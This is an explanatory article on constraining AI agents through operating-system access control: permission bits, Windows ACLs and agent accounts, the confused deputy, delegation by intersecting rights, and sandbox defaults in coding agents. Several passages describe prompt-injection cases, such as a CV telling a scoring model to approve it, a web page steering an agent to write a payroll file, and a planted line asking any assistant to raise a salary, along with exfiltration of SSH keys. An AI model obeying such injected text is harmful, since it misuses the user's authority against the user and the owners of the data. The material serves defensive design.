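# Limiting AI agents by the permissions of the account that runs them

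## How an operating system decides what a program may do

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions such as running commands or editing files. When a person starts an agent on an ordinary computer, it normally has all the permissions of that person's account, so it can open, change and delete whatever the person can, and launch the same programs. Access control, the part of an operating system that allows or refuses such actions, treats an agent like any other program.

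Designers developed access control long before language models, to solve a different problem. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that established much of the field's vocabulary, has as its key concern several people using one computer when they should not all have the same authority. Most of what follows, including the trouble with agents, comes from that starting point.

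### From the model's text to the kernel's check

A language model produces only text, so it needs tools to act. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. Suppose someone with the account alice asks an agent to correct a figure in a payroll file. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as "write file", and gives its arguments, in this case the path /srv/accounts/payroll.csv and the new contents. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, parses the tool call and runs the matching code.

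That code can access the disk only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls disks, memory and devices. It checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns a result. The harness turns the result into text and adds it to the model's input for its next step.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats each action as a sample from the model given the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and results, and the agent's stored memory. None of those inputs enters the kernel's decision. The system call carries a path and a kind of access, and the kernel adds what it already holds about the calling process (the running program), above all the account it runs under. The call has no field for the prompt or for the fact that a model picked the path, so a text editor that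 alice had opened by hand could send exactly the same request.

### User IDs, group IDs and permission bits

Linux identifies accounts by number. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, every process has several user IDs and group IDs. The real ID identifies the process's owner, the effective ID determines access to resources such as shared memory, and a separate filesystem ID, normally the same as the effective ID, determines access to files. Each process also has a list of supplementary groups, so one account can belong to several groups at once. The kernel also checks user IDs when one process sends another a signal, which is how programs stop each other. An agent running as alice can therefore usually shut down alice's other programs and change alice's files.

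Each file has an owner, a group, and nine permission bits in three sets of three. The bits in each set stand for read, write and execute. On a directory, the execute bit means permission to search, which lets a process pass through the directory to reach something inside. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* gives the rule for choosing a set. If the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the kernel uses the first set. If it doesn't, but one of the process's groups matches the file's group, the kernel uses the second. Otherwise, it uses the third. Because the kernel uses only one set, an owner whose own set doesn't permit reading cannot read the file, even if the owner belongs to the file's group and the group's set permits it.

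Administrators usually write the bits as three digits, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Suppose payroll.csv has mode 640, with alice as its owner and finance as its group. Of two other accounts, bob and carol, only bob belongs to finance.

| Account | Set of bits that applies | Digit | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alice (owner) | first | 6 = 4 + 2 | yes | yes | no |
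| bob (group member) | second | 4 | yes | no | no |
| carol (outsider) | third | 0 | no | no | no |

The table assumes that all three accounts can reach payroll.csv. Before the kernel reaches the file, it checks that the account has search permission on every directory in the path. If the account lacks that permission on any of them, the attempt fails with "Permission denied", regardless of the file's own permission bits.

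Root, the administrator account with user ID 0, is exempt from nearly all of these rules. It bypasses the checks on reading and writing, and the Linux man-pages note only one remaining check, which is that root can execute a file only if at least one of its three execute bits is set. The permissions in the table above therefore barely restrict an agent started as root.

### The access matrix, and who gets a row in it

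The payroll table is a fragment of a larger object, the access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described. It has a row for every subject (whatever can act) and a column for every object (whatever a subject can act on). The entry R(s, o) lists what subject s may do to object o. Here:

- R(alice, payroll.csv) = {read, write}
- R(bob, payroll.csv) = {read}
- R(carol, payroll.csv) = { }, the empty set

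*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes two ways to store the access matrix. A system can store each column with its object, as an access control list (ACL) of who may do what to that object. Or it can store each row with its subject, as a list of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that lets whoever presents it use the object it names. Linux and Windows mostly use ACLs. Linux's nine permission bits are a very short ACL, with entries for one user, one group and everyone else.

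The matrix does not define what a subject is, so in principle every running process could have its own row. Miller and colleagues give a practical reason why ACL systems do not work that way. A list stored with a file has to name its subjects, and somebody has to keep those names up to date, but processes start and stop constantly. ACL systems therefore group processes into principals, usually user accounts, which an administrator can enumerate and reason about. As of 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Administrators sometimes created an account for a single program, and still do, but by default alice's agent has no row of its own and uses alice's.

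### SIDs, access tokens and lists on Windows

Windows identifies each account or group by a security identifier, or SID, instead of a small number. The built-in Administrators group has the SID S-1-5-32-544. Microsoft's *Security identifiers* explains the parts: 1 is the revision of the format, 5 the authority that issued it, 32 the built-in domain and 544 the group within that domain. Windows never reuses a SID, so an employee who leaves a company and later returns gets a new account with a new SID and none of the old account's access.

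When a user signs in, Windows creates an access token, and every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, the token holds security identifiers (SIDs) for the user, the user's groups and the sign-in session, along with the privileges required for certain system tasks and some other settings.

On Windows, a file has an access control list (ACL) whose entries each allow or deny certain rights to one user or group. As Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects* explains, the system looks for entries that match any user or group security identifier (SID) in the token, and the rights they allow add up. If bob belongs to finance, and one entry lets finance read while another lets bob write, bob can do both. Linux applies only one set of permission bits, so rights from different sets never add up.

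The order of the entries also matters because Windows reads them in sequence and stops once they have allowed everything in the request or denied any part of it, according to Microsoft's *Access control lists*. A denial placed below entries that already allow the whole request therefore has no effect. Anyone who sets these lists by hand can also confuse an empty list, which denies everyone access to the object, with a missing list, which gives everyone full access.

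Both systems pass identity from one program to the next. This matters for agents because the harness does little of the work itself. It starts a command shell, the shell starts a compiler or a test runner, and that program starts others. On Linux, each new child process receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs. When the child then loads a different program, the real ID and the supplementary groups stay the same, according to the Linux man-pages. The effective ID can change, mainly when the new program is a set-user-ID program, whose file is marked so that the kernel runs it as the file's owner. On Windows, a new process runs in the security context of the process that created it. If the parent is impersonating another user, the child still gets the parent's own token, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)*. A script that the agent writes and then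 runs therefore has all of alice's rights.

### Rules an owner can change and rules an owner cannot

The matrix shows only who has access at a given moment, and permissions can change. To determine whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X, Saltzer and Schroeder check first whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. In the payroll example, carol currently has no access, but alice, or an agent running as alice, can let her read the file by changing its mode from 640 to 644 with one command.

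Controls like these, which the creator of an object may change, are called discretionary. They include permission bits and the Windows lists above, whose full name is discretionary access control lists. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules for the whole system, and a file's owner cannot relax them. For example, ADEPT, a system from the time of the 1975 tutorial, tracked the classification levels of all the data that went into a file and labelled the output with the highest of those levels.

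SELinux is the usual example on Linux today, and Christodorescu and colleagues place policies of its kind at the interface between process and kernel, the same point at which the kernel checks permission bits. A request has to satisfy both. If a mandatory rule bars a process from writing to payroll.csv, nothing alice does to the mode will let that process write, and if the mode refuses the process, a generous mandatory rule will not help it. The effective permissions are whatever survives every check. (Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS likewise let the kernel hold one process to tighter rules than its account has.)

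### Least privilege and ambient authority

The standard rule for how much a program should be able to do is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder list it among eight design principles and say that every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit damage from accident or error, which applies well to agents, since an agent can delete the wrong directory without anyone attacking it. They also pointed out that if fewer programs have a right, there are fewer to audit when someone misuses it.

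The principle covers programs as well as users, but account-based systems have always applied it better to users. A spelling checker that alice starts can read the payroll file because it runs with her permissions. People have tolerated this because a spelling checker does roughly what its programmers wrote. An agent's behaviour depends on a request in plain language and on whatever it reads while carrying out that request, so, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, no developer can list the agent's permissions in advance as the developer of a phone app can.

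An instruction in the prompt to leave the payroll file alone may well reduce accidents, but it does not alter R(alice, payroll.csv). It belongs with the features that Saltzer and Schroeder excluded from their definition of "protection". They kept the word for mechanisms that control access, and left out features that serve only to prevent mistakes because those do nothing against a determined user.

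The spelling checker and the agent both have ambient authority, meaning rights that a program can use simply because of the account it runs under, without receiving them from anyone. The program gives a file name, and the kernel looks for anything in the account's identity that would permit the access. The program never specifies which right to use, or on whose behalf. In a capability system, it would have to present a particular ticket that both identifies the file and authorises its use.

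### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) illustrates what ambient authority can lead to with a story that Hardy calls nearly true. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler named FORT was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's group had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the language and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT, so they gave it special permission to write files in SYSX.

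The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

No check had failed. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over SYSX, but it could not tell the system which to use for which file. It therefore used its own permission to carry out the user's request, a pattern security engineers have since called a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) defines this pattern formally. Priv(x) is the set of privileges that x holds, where each privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource. There is a confused deputy when (o, r) is not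 in Priv(U) but is in Priv(D), U sends D a request, and D carries out (o, r) as a consequence. In the Tymshare case, U is the user, D is the compiler, and the pair is (write, BILL).

One possible repair was to check file names inside the compiler, but the compiler would have needed to know every sensitive file in SYSX, present and future, and the check would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using. That handled this case, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy concluded that capabilities must be the foundation of a system. The user would give the compiler a capability, a kind of ticket, for the output file, the compiler would hold its own for STAT, and the name BILL alone would not give access to that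 file. Hardy worked at Key Logic, which built a capability system, so he was not neutral about the remedy, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

### Prompt injection

An agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The problem arises because developers put their own instructions and somebody else's text into a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as though a firm boundary separated the two.

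Researchers disagree about what counts as a prompt injection. One earlier definition includes any prompt inside a data input. Siu and colleagues object that this is too broad, because a user may want the agent to follow the instructions in a file. They count an instruction in material the agent reads as an indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition seems better, but applying it requires information that file permissions do not record.

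Gallo's four conditions apply here with little change. U is now the author of a web page, D is the agent running as alice, and the pair is (write, payroll.csv). The author has no rights over the file but alice does, and the page leads the agent to write to it. This case is worse than Tymshare's in one respect, because the agent has only alice's authority. The compiler could have been told to use the user's authority for the user's file, but the author of a web page typically has no account on alice's machine, so the agent has no lesser authority to switch to.

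David C argues that this fault is harder to fix in a language model than in ordinary software. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, and databases have a reliable cure for the related fault of SQL injection because a query can keep instructions and data apart. A language model has no such separation inside it, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises putting limits on the system's actions outside the model. "Inherently" may prove too strong, because the technology changes quickly, but the design advice holds while the fault remains possible. The damage is bounded by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which for an agent that can run any command means everything alice's account allows.

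Hardy's tickets would tighten that limit. An agent with no ticket for the payroll file could not open it, even if a web page contained instructions to do so. Injected text could still influence which of its tickets the agent used. Gallo makes a similar point about capabilities that a program keeps and uses outside the request they came with.

### One account, two actors

Suppose alice opens a terminal and deletes an old report. An hour later her agent deletes another one, following an instruction on a web page. Gallo describes each event by its operation, its resource and its lineage, meaning the chain of causes that led to it. Ordinary authorisation ignores lineage and decides based on the operation, the resource and who holds the right. The two deletions differ only in lineage, so it treats them the same way. Siu and colleagues make the same point about tasks, noting that an identically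 worded request to delete a file can be legitimate cleanup in one setting and destruction of data in another.

Checking only the account is enough for the problem in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. Alice and bob are different people with different accounts, so the kernel can tell them apart when bob tries to write to payroll.csv. The tutorial could assume that whatever ran as alice was largely alice's doing. It defines a principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system, and a log that records only accounts will attribute any deletion made under alice's account to alice.

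An agent breaks that assumption but still passes every check that relies on it. It acts on alice's behalf, sometimes on instructions she never gave, and is limited only by R(alice, o) for every object o on the machine, from the payroll file to her saved passwords. The kernel can hold the agent to fewer rights than alice has only if it can distinguish the agent by a separate account or by a restriction that it applies to the agent's processes and everything they start.

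## Choosing the account an agent runs under

Alice can run her agent under her own account, either with all of that account's rights or with the kernel restricting the agent's processes to fewer. An administrator can instead create a local account just for the agent. The company can also run one agent for everybody on a server, under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The choice determines whose rights the kernel checks and whose name appears in the log.

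| Account | What the agent can reach | Name in the log | Setup | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | Everything the user can | The user's | None | A spare machine with nothing private on it |
| User's own, with reduced rights | The part of the user's files and network that a policy leaves open | The user's, unless the system also tags the agent's processes | A policy, and software that applies it | Coding and other quick work on the user's files |
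| Separate local account | Its own files, whatever people share with it, and whatever is open to all accounts | The agent's | An administrator creates the account, then people share folders with it | Long tasks that run beside the user's own work |
| Shared service account | Usually everything that any of its users might need | The service's, unless it also records the user | Roles on each system, and a check of each user's rights | Jobs with no single person behind them |

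Running the agent under the user's own account needs no setup, because the agent can use the compiler, settings and signed-in programs that alice already has. It can also reach everything else her account can, which is reasonable on a machine that holds one project and no passwords, but a poor choice on the laptop she uses for all her other work and personal tasks.

Running the agent in the user's account with reduced rights keeps most of the convenience. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) calls this process isolation. The agent's code runs in the user's environment, inside a boundary that blocks access to files and network domains a policy doesn't allow. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, where a developer is waiting for each result, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, uses it for the code it generates. However, the log still lists the agent's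 actions under the user's name. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* offers tags on the agent's processes and access tokens to address this, but there Microsoft promises only that Entra, its identity service, "will help" distinguish agent actions from human ones.

With a separate local account, the operating system can distinguish the agent from alice using mechanisms it has had for decades. On Windows, the account also gets its own session, so the agent does not share alice's desktop, clipboard or input devices. Microsoft suggests this for work that involves many long-running processes or needs its own desktop. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on two extra local users on Windows. The drawback is that someone has to share the project with the agent, which also starts without alice's credentials and personal settings. This improves security but is inconvenient when the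 build needs them.

A service account tends to accumulate permissions. If an assistant answers questions for the whole company, its account must be able to look up whatever any employee is allowed to ask about, so its permissions drift towards those of all employees combined. In a common case described in Microsoft's guidance on agent identities, a team gives an agent a broad read role because its first job only involves reading. When the job expands to fixing the problems it finds, the team adds broader permissions than the fix requires instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft advises giving every agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. If several agents share one secret, nobody can tell which of them acted, and withdrawing access from one of them is slow.

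### Impersonation, delegation and the intersection rule

The Linux vendor Red Hat distinguishes two ways for an agent to act on someone's behalf, impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates a user presents the user's credential and receives all the user's rights, while an agent with delegated access keeps its own identity and receives a limited set of rights. Running an agent unrestricted in alice's account is the local equivalent of impersonation. Red Hat objects to impersonation because it gives the agent more rights than it needs and because, when one agent calls another, every action in the chain appears under the user's name.

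Delegation needs a rule for combining the user's rights with the agent's. Red Hat intersects the two sets, so that only what appears in both survives. Adding the task as a third set gives:

effective permissions = user's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's grant

Suppose alice asks an agent to correct a figure in payroll.csv, and the relevant rights are these:

- alice's rights = {read payroll, write payroll, delete report, read saved passwords}
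- agent's grant = {read payroll, write payroll, delete report, read salary database}
- task's grant = {read payroll, write payroll, read salary database}
- effective permissions = {read payroll, write payroll}

The agent cannot use the saved passwords because nobody granted it access to them, and it cannot delete the report because correcting a figure does not require that. Whoever set up the agent allowed it to read the salary database, and whoever defined the task thought the database would be useful for checking the figure, but alice cannot read it, so an agent working for her cannot either. If carol, who holds none of these rights, makes the same request to the same agent, it has no permissions at all.

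Red Hat demonstrated the two-set rule with five documents. A user in the Finance and Admin departments can open three of them directly, but only two through an agent whose grant covers Finance and Engineering. One is the quarterly financial report, since Finance is in both sets. The other is a meeting summary, which the rule doesn't restrict because reading it requires no permission.

The rule extends to chains of agents, and each added agent can only remove permissions. If a user with Engineering and Finance permissions delegates to that same agent, and it asks a reviewing agent with Engineering and Admin for a second opinion, only Engineering is common to all three. The credential that reaches the document store lists the user and both agents, so an investigator can see who asked whom.

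The permissions granted for the task are the hardest of the three sets to supply, because alice will not list them each time she types a request. In its guidance, Microsoft suggests preparing small roles in advance, such as one for creating a draft ticket, and activating each role only while the work that needs it is running. The agent keeps the same identity from task to task, but its rights change. Microsoft also notes that temporary access becomes permanent if it has no expiry date.

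### Why a separate account does not produce the intersection

Suppose an administrator creates an account called alice-agent and gives it read and write access to payroll.csv. When a process under that account opens the file, the kernel looks up R(alice-agent, payroll.csv), not R(alice, payroll.csv). Despite the similar names, the kernel has no record that alice-agent works for alice.

The agent's rights stay within alice's only as long as somebody updates them when hers change. If alice moves to another job and the administrator removes her access to payroll.csv, the entry for alice-agent remains until someone removes it too. Until then, alice can ask her agent to open a file she can't open herself.

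A new account also starts with more than people have deliberately given it. On Linux, alice-agent can read every file that is readable by everyone and lies in a directory it can search. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent account can reach any folder that all authenticated users can reach, such as public user profiles, and it can use the apps installed for all users. What the account can reach is a union:

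reach of alice-agent = what people share with it ∪ what is open to every account ∪ its own files

Alice can normally reach the open folders too, so an agent that uses them seldom exceeds her rights, but it does exceed the access it was granted. If a colleague puts a salary list in a public folder, every agent on the machine can read it, whatever alice intended.

Reduced rights within alice's account work better in this respect. The kernel checks each request against alice's current rights and then against the restriction, and the request must pass both, so the agent's limit stays correct when her rights change. This arrangement has the weaker log but the firmer upper limit. An organisation that wants both the stronger log and the firmer limit needs a separate account and a mechanism that ties its rights to the user's.

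On a single computer, the simplest way to keep the agent's permissions within alice's is to have alice share files with the agent's account herself. She can normally share only files she controls, so the agent's access is at first no broader than hers, and she can withdraw it when the task ends. An administrator could give the agent access to files that alice can't use. For a service on a network, a separate program can check each request and allow only what both alice and the agent are permitted to do, as the policy engine in Red Hat's demonstration does.

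### Windows agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft has built the separate account into Windows 11. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced it that October together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps and files. Windows runs the agent's programs under the agent's own standard account, which has no administrator rights. People share files with that account as they would with a relative or coworker who uses the same computer, and Windows enforces those permissions with ordinary access control lists. Microsoft pointed out a month later that administrators can use their existing account and event-log tools to monitor what the account does.

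This account works in the agent workspace, a Windows session with a desktop separate from the user's. Windows treats the agent as a second user, so it may warn that someone else is still using the PC if the user shuts down during an active Copilot Actions conversation. On some company machines, profiles for agent accounts stayed on the disk after the conversation ended, and Microsoft lists this as a known issue.

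The whole feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for every user of the device. An agent can then ask for read and write access to six known folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Since preview build 26100.7344, the user has been able to choose one of three settings for each agent:

- "Allow always" lets the agent into the six folders whenever it needs them.
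- "Ask every time" makes Windows ask the user at each request.
- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse.

Windows asks for consent unless the user has chosen otherwise.

The limits also cover agent connectors, which are small servers that let an agent use an app or a system tool. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, a contained connector has no direct access to the user's files, settings, credentials or open windows. It can use the internet and run programs under the agent's account. When a connector asks for access, the user's consent applies to the whole host app (the app the person is using), not just to that connector. If alice clicks to give a document-sorting connector access to her files, every other connector in the same app gets access too, and any of them could send her files over the internet.

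Microsoft says that an agent must never have more permissions than the user who started it, including administrator rights, and that its privileges should be granular, specific and time-bound. The controls released with this principle only partly enforce it. A standard account rules out administrator rights, and the prompts keep the user involved. But a setting that opens six folders together is not very granular, "Allow always" has no end date, and an ordinary access check on the agent's account does not compare its rights with the user's. Microsoft has said it will add stricter rules for agent accounts in later releases.

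As of December 2026, Microsoft still offers separate Windows accounts for agents, but under a different name. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced the agent workspace as a private preview, and the feature's support page, last updated in December 2025, still calls it experimental. Microsoft's current developer page instead lists session containers, which give an agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard. They are part of Microsoft Execution Containers, a system for confining agents that reached general release on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. An agent gets this protection only if its developer has adopted the system, as Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* notes, so an agent that someone downloads and starts may still run with all of that person's rights. Microsoft's October announcement,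 *Microsoft Execution Containers*, listed Entra's role in distinguishing agents from people as coming "soon".

### A service account with more rights than its user

An employee asks the company's assistant to list everyone's salary. She has no access to the HR database, but the assistant does, because it also does administrative work there. If it runs the query, she sees salaries she has no permission to view.

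Siu and colleagues use this example to define a confused deputy among agents. Let E be the set of pairs (s, t) such that s may access t. An action that accesses a target is a confused deputy attack when

(user, target) ∉ E and (agent, target) ∈ E

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. This is the Tymshare compiler again, and Gallo's definition in different notation. It is also exactly the case that the intersection rule excludes, since a right that is missing from the user's set cannot be in the result.

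Siu and colleagues attribute the fault to the agent's failure to recognise that it should act with the user's permissions and not its own. That description is fair, but the agent would be a bad place for the fix, because a language model would have to do the recognising. Red Hat's agents hold no credentials and do not check permissions. The policy engine makes every decision outside them. In the demonstration, a user from outside HR cannot get the HR guidelines even through an agent that has access to all departments.

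The engine also rejects any request that has no user behind it. This closes a gap, but it would block a nightly clean-up job too. Such a job justifies a service account, but it has no user whose permissions can limit the agent, so only the agent's grant and the task's grant restrict what it can do.

For everything else, each request has to include the user's identity. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the model choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. The credential alone doesn't identify the user to the service. Microsoft's guidance therefore has each service check roles and scope again on every call, without trusting the software that passed the request on. Microsoft also recommends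 logging the agent, the role it used and the person it was acting for. If the log records only a service account with 500 users, it can't show which of them asked for a deletion.

### A user with more rights than the author of the text

Even when the intersection is correct, a user can get another user's agent to change a file that he has no right to change. Suppose bob can read payroll.csv but cannot write to it. He adds a line to a shared document telling any assistant that reads it to raise his salary, and alice's agent reads the document while correcting her figure. If the model follows bob's line, the kernel allows the write, because alice's rights, the agent's grant and the task's grant all include writing to payroll.csv.

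This is another case of prompt injection. It fits Gallo's definition of a confused deputy but not that of Siu and colleagues, because the user who started the task does have access. The label matters less than the fact that checking alice's rights more carefully would not have helped. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that default settings in ServiceNow's Now Assist platform left its agents open to instructions that could make them copy or alter company data through prompt injection.

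Surapani and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two records that a system would need. The first shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The second shows where each piece of content came from and where it may go. An email inbox belongs in both, because the agent may have permission to read it and strangers can leave text in it. Accounts and access control lists supply only the first record. To stop bob, the system would also need the second, to trace the write back to a line of his.

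Siu and colleagues try to define exactly what that requires. A system must identify which of the agent's inputs acted as instructions for an action, and then where those inputs came from. They present both steps as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate. Even the ideal version conflicts with one of their own examples, in which a user tells a cooking assistant to order ingredients and text on the recipe website specifies which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But their formal definition of a secure action allows an unauthorised source whenever the action serves the user's task. Buying the ingredients does serve it, so the purchase counts as secure under the definition.

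The account's permissions limit what the agent can do if it follows bob's line. With the permissions in the payroll example, it can alter payroll.csv, but it cannot get at alice's saved passwords or delete her report. Splitting the job between two roles would limit it further. Microsoft's guidance recommends different roles for gathering evidence and for making changes, so the agent could read the shared document under a role that cannot write to payroll.csv, then make the correction under one that cannot open the document. This works only if the agent does not carry bob's words into the second step in its notes, and file permissions cannot be used to check whose words the notes contain.

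## Setting read, write and execute rights on files and directories

Whichever account alice picks, somebody has to decide which files the agent can read and which it can change. Few people write these rules themselves, so most agents use the product's default rules.

### Reading almost everything, writing in one directory

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine but write only in the workspace, the directory where the user started it. It has no internet access unless the user allows it. OpenAI describes these defaults as a balance between effectiveness and safety. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has similar file defaults when the user turns on its sandbox, in which the operating system limits what commands can do. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer except certain denied directories, but can write only to the working directory,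 a temporary directory and any directories the user adds.

A coding agent seldom needs to write outside its project, and a stray write elsewhere may be hard to undo. But it does need to read outside the project, because compilers, libraries and settings are stored all over the disk. For example, the sample settings in *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, by the software firm makandra, block reading of the home directory except for the current project and twelve other paths, including the Ruby and Node version managers, two caches and Git's settings.

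A fixed boundary also means people don't have to approve every command. Zhao (2026) writes in *Aegis OS* that a typical 30-step coding task includes 13 to 18 operations that change something. People who face that many prompts tend to approve them unread. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its own use. Turning on the sandbox no longer guarantees fewer prompts, because Anthropic changed a default in version 2.1.324. Sandboxed commands now go through the usual approval rules unless the user also sets `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to true.

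By default, the agent can read sensitive files. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives two examples, the SSH keys in `~/.ssh` and the cloud credentials in `~/.aws/credentials`. The agent can normally also read the browser's profile folder, including its cookies and history, and the source code of every other project on the disk. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

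Letting an agent read a secret risks leaking it. Whatever a command prints goes into the model's input, which most agents send to another company's server, and injected text could then lead the agent to send the secret somewhere worse. Anthropic therefore treats file limits and network limits as a pair. An agent compromised by an injection can send out the SSH keys it has read if its network access isn't limited, and it can tamper with the system to gain network access if its file access isn't limited. Broad read access is tolerable while the network is closed, as it is by default in Codex, but much less so once someone opens it.

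Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a Linux sandbox for agents, go further and want the rest of the home directory denied by default. Zhao's system does this on Linux by mounting an empty directory over the home directory. This is safer than listing the secret files, since a list covers only the places somebody thought of. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so a user who blocks `~/.ssh` but forgets the folder of a lesser-known cloud tool has protected only the SSH keys. When denying the home directory breaks a program, the user can reopen the paths it needs, but each one should be checked first. One of the twelve paths makandra reopens is the settings folder of GitLab's command-line tool, where such tools typically keep an access token.

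### What the kernel checks for each action

If the agent runs under a separate account such as alice-agent, ordinary Unix permissions may be the only rules controlling its access to files. They still apply inside a sandbox. The table shows which permission bits the kernel checks when a process acts on the file notes.txt in the directory ledger.

| Action | Needed on notes.txt | Needed on ledger |
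|---|---|---|
| Read the contents | read | execute |
| Change the contents | write | execute |
| Run it as a program | execute (and read, for a script) | execute |
| Create it | nothing, as it does not exist yet | write and execute |
| Delete or rename it | nothing | write and execute |

A Unix directory is a list of names that point to files, and deleting a file means removing its name from the list. When an account tries to delete a file, the kernel therefore checks the account's rights to the directory and ignores the file's own permission bits. If Alice sets a file to mode 600, alice-agent can't read it, but if alice-agent can write to the directory, it can still delete the file and put a different one there under the same name. In a directory with the sticky bit set, such as `/tmp`, only the file's owner, the directory's owner and root can delete or rename a file.

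An account with read but not execute permission on a directory can list the names of the files in it but can't open them. An account with execute but not read can open any file whose name it already knows, if the file's own permissions allow it. Protecting a folder of keys therefore requires removing execute, because key files have conventional names that an account can guess without listing the directory.

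The execute bit on a file is a weak control, because a program such as Python only needs to read a script to run it. Neither Codex nor Claude Code has a separate execute right in its file rules, so in practice an agent can run most of what it can read.

To give alice-agent its own rights to payroll.csv, alice can add an entry to the file's POSIX access control list, a Linux extension that holds entries for further users and groups. Every list with such entries also has a mask, which sets an upper limit on them:

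effective rights = entry ∩ mask

The mask applies to the additional users, to all groups and to nobody else, so the owner's rights and those of outsiders stay as they are. The trouble is that on a file with such a list, the middle digit of the mode sets the mask. Suppose alice gives alice-agent read and write, and a month later sets the file to 640 out of habit:

{read, write} ∩ {read} = {read}

The entry for alice-agent still shows read and write, but the mask blocks its writes. Widening the mask by accident is a worse mistake. If alice later sets the file's mode to 660 so that a colleague in finance can edit it, the mask widens and alice-agent can write to the file again too.

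Another common surprise is that alice can't edit the files her agent creates. They belong to alice-agent, usually with mode 644, which lets her only read them. She can delete those directly in her own folder, but not those in a subfolder the agent made, such as a build directory. Git also refuses by default to work in a repository that belongs to another user. A default access control list on the project's directories, which the kernel copies to each new file, can give alice the missing rights. But if a program creates a file with mode 644, that also sets the list's mask to read, so alice can still only read the file.

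### The same rule in Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

When the agent runs under alice's own account, something other than the permission bits has to restrict it. For example, a rule might let the agent read everything but write only in `/repo`, and not in `/repo/.git`. Linux has two common ways to enforce this rule, and macOS has one.

Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process give up rights without root. The process declares which kinds of access the kernel should control, such as writing, creating and removing files, and then adds rules that permit some of them in particular directories. The kernel refuses any declared kind of access that no rule permits. A rule on a directory covers everything below it, and rules can only add rights, so if `/repo` is writable, no rule can exclude `.git`. To protect `.git`, a developer has to permit writing in `/repo/src` and `/repo/build` separately.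 The agent then can't create files directly in `/repo`, because a rule permitting that would also apply to `.git`.

Wang and Zheng use Landlock for all their fixed file rules. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't start on an older kernel, which is better than silently applying a weaker policy. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex uses Landlock as a fallback on machines that can't support its usual method, and won't run under a policy that the fallback can't enforce.

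The usual method is bubblewrap, a small program that starts a process with its own arrangement of mounts. A mount attaches a directory tree at some path, and it can be read-only even where the files underneath are writable. OpenAI layers the mounts from broad to narrow:

```
--ro-bind / /
--bind /repo /repo
--ro-bind /repo/.git /repo/.git
```

The first line makes the whole disk read-only, the second makes the project writable, and the third makes `.git` read-only again. Rules can be nested further. In an example from *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026), the repository is writable, a secrets folder inside it is blocked, and one folder of public keys inside the secrets folder is readable.

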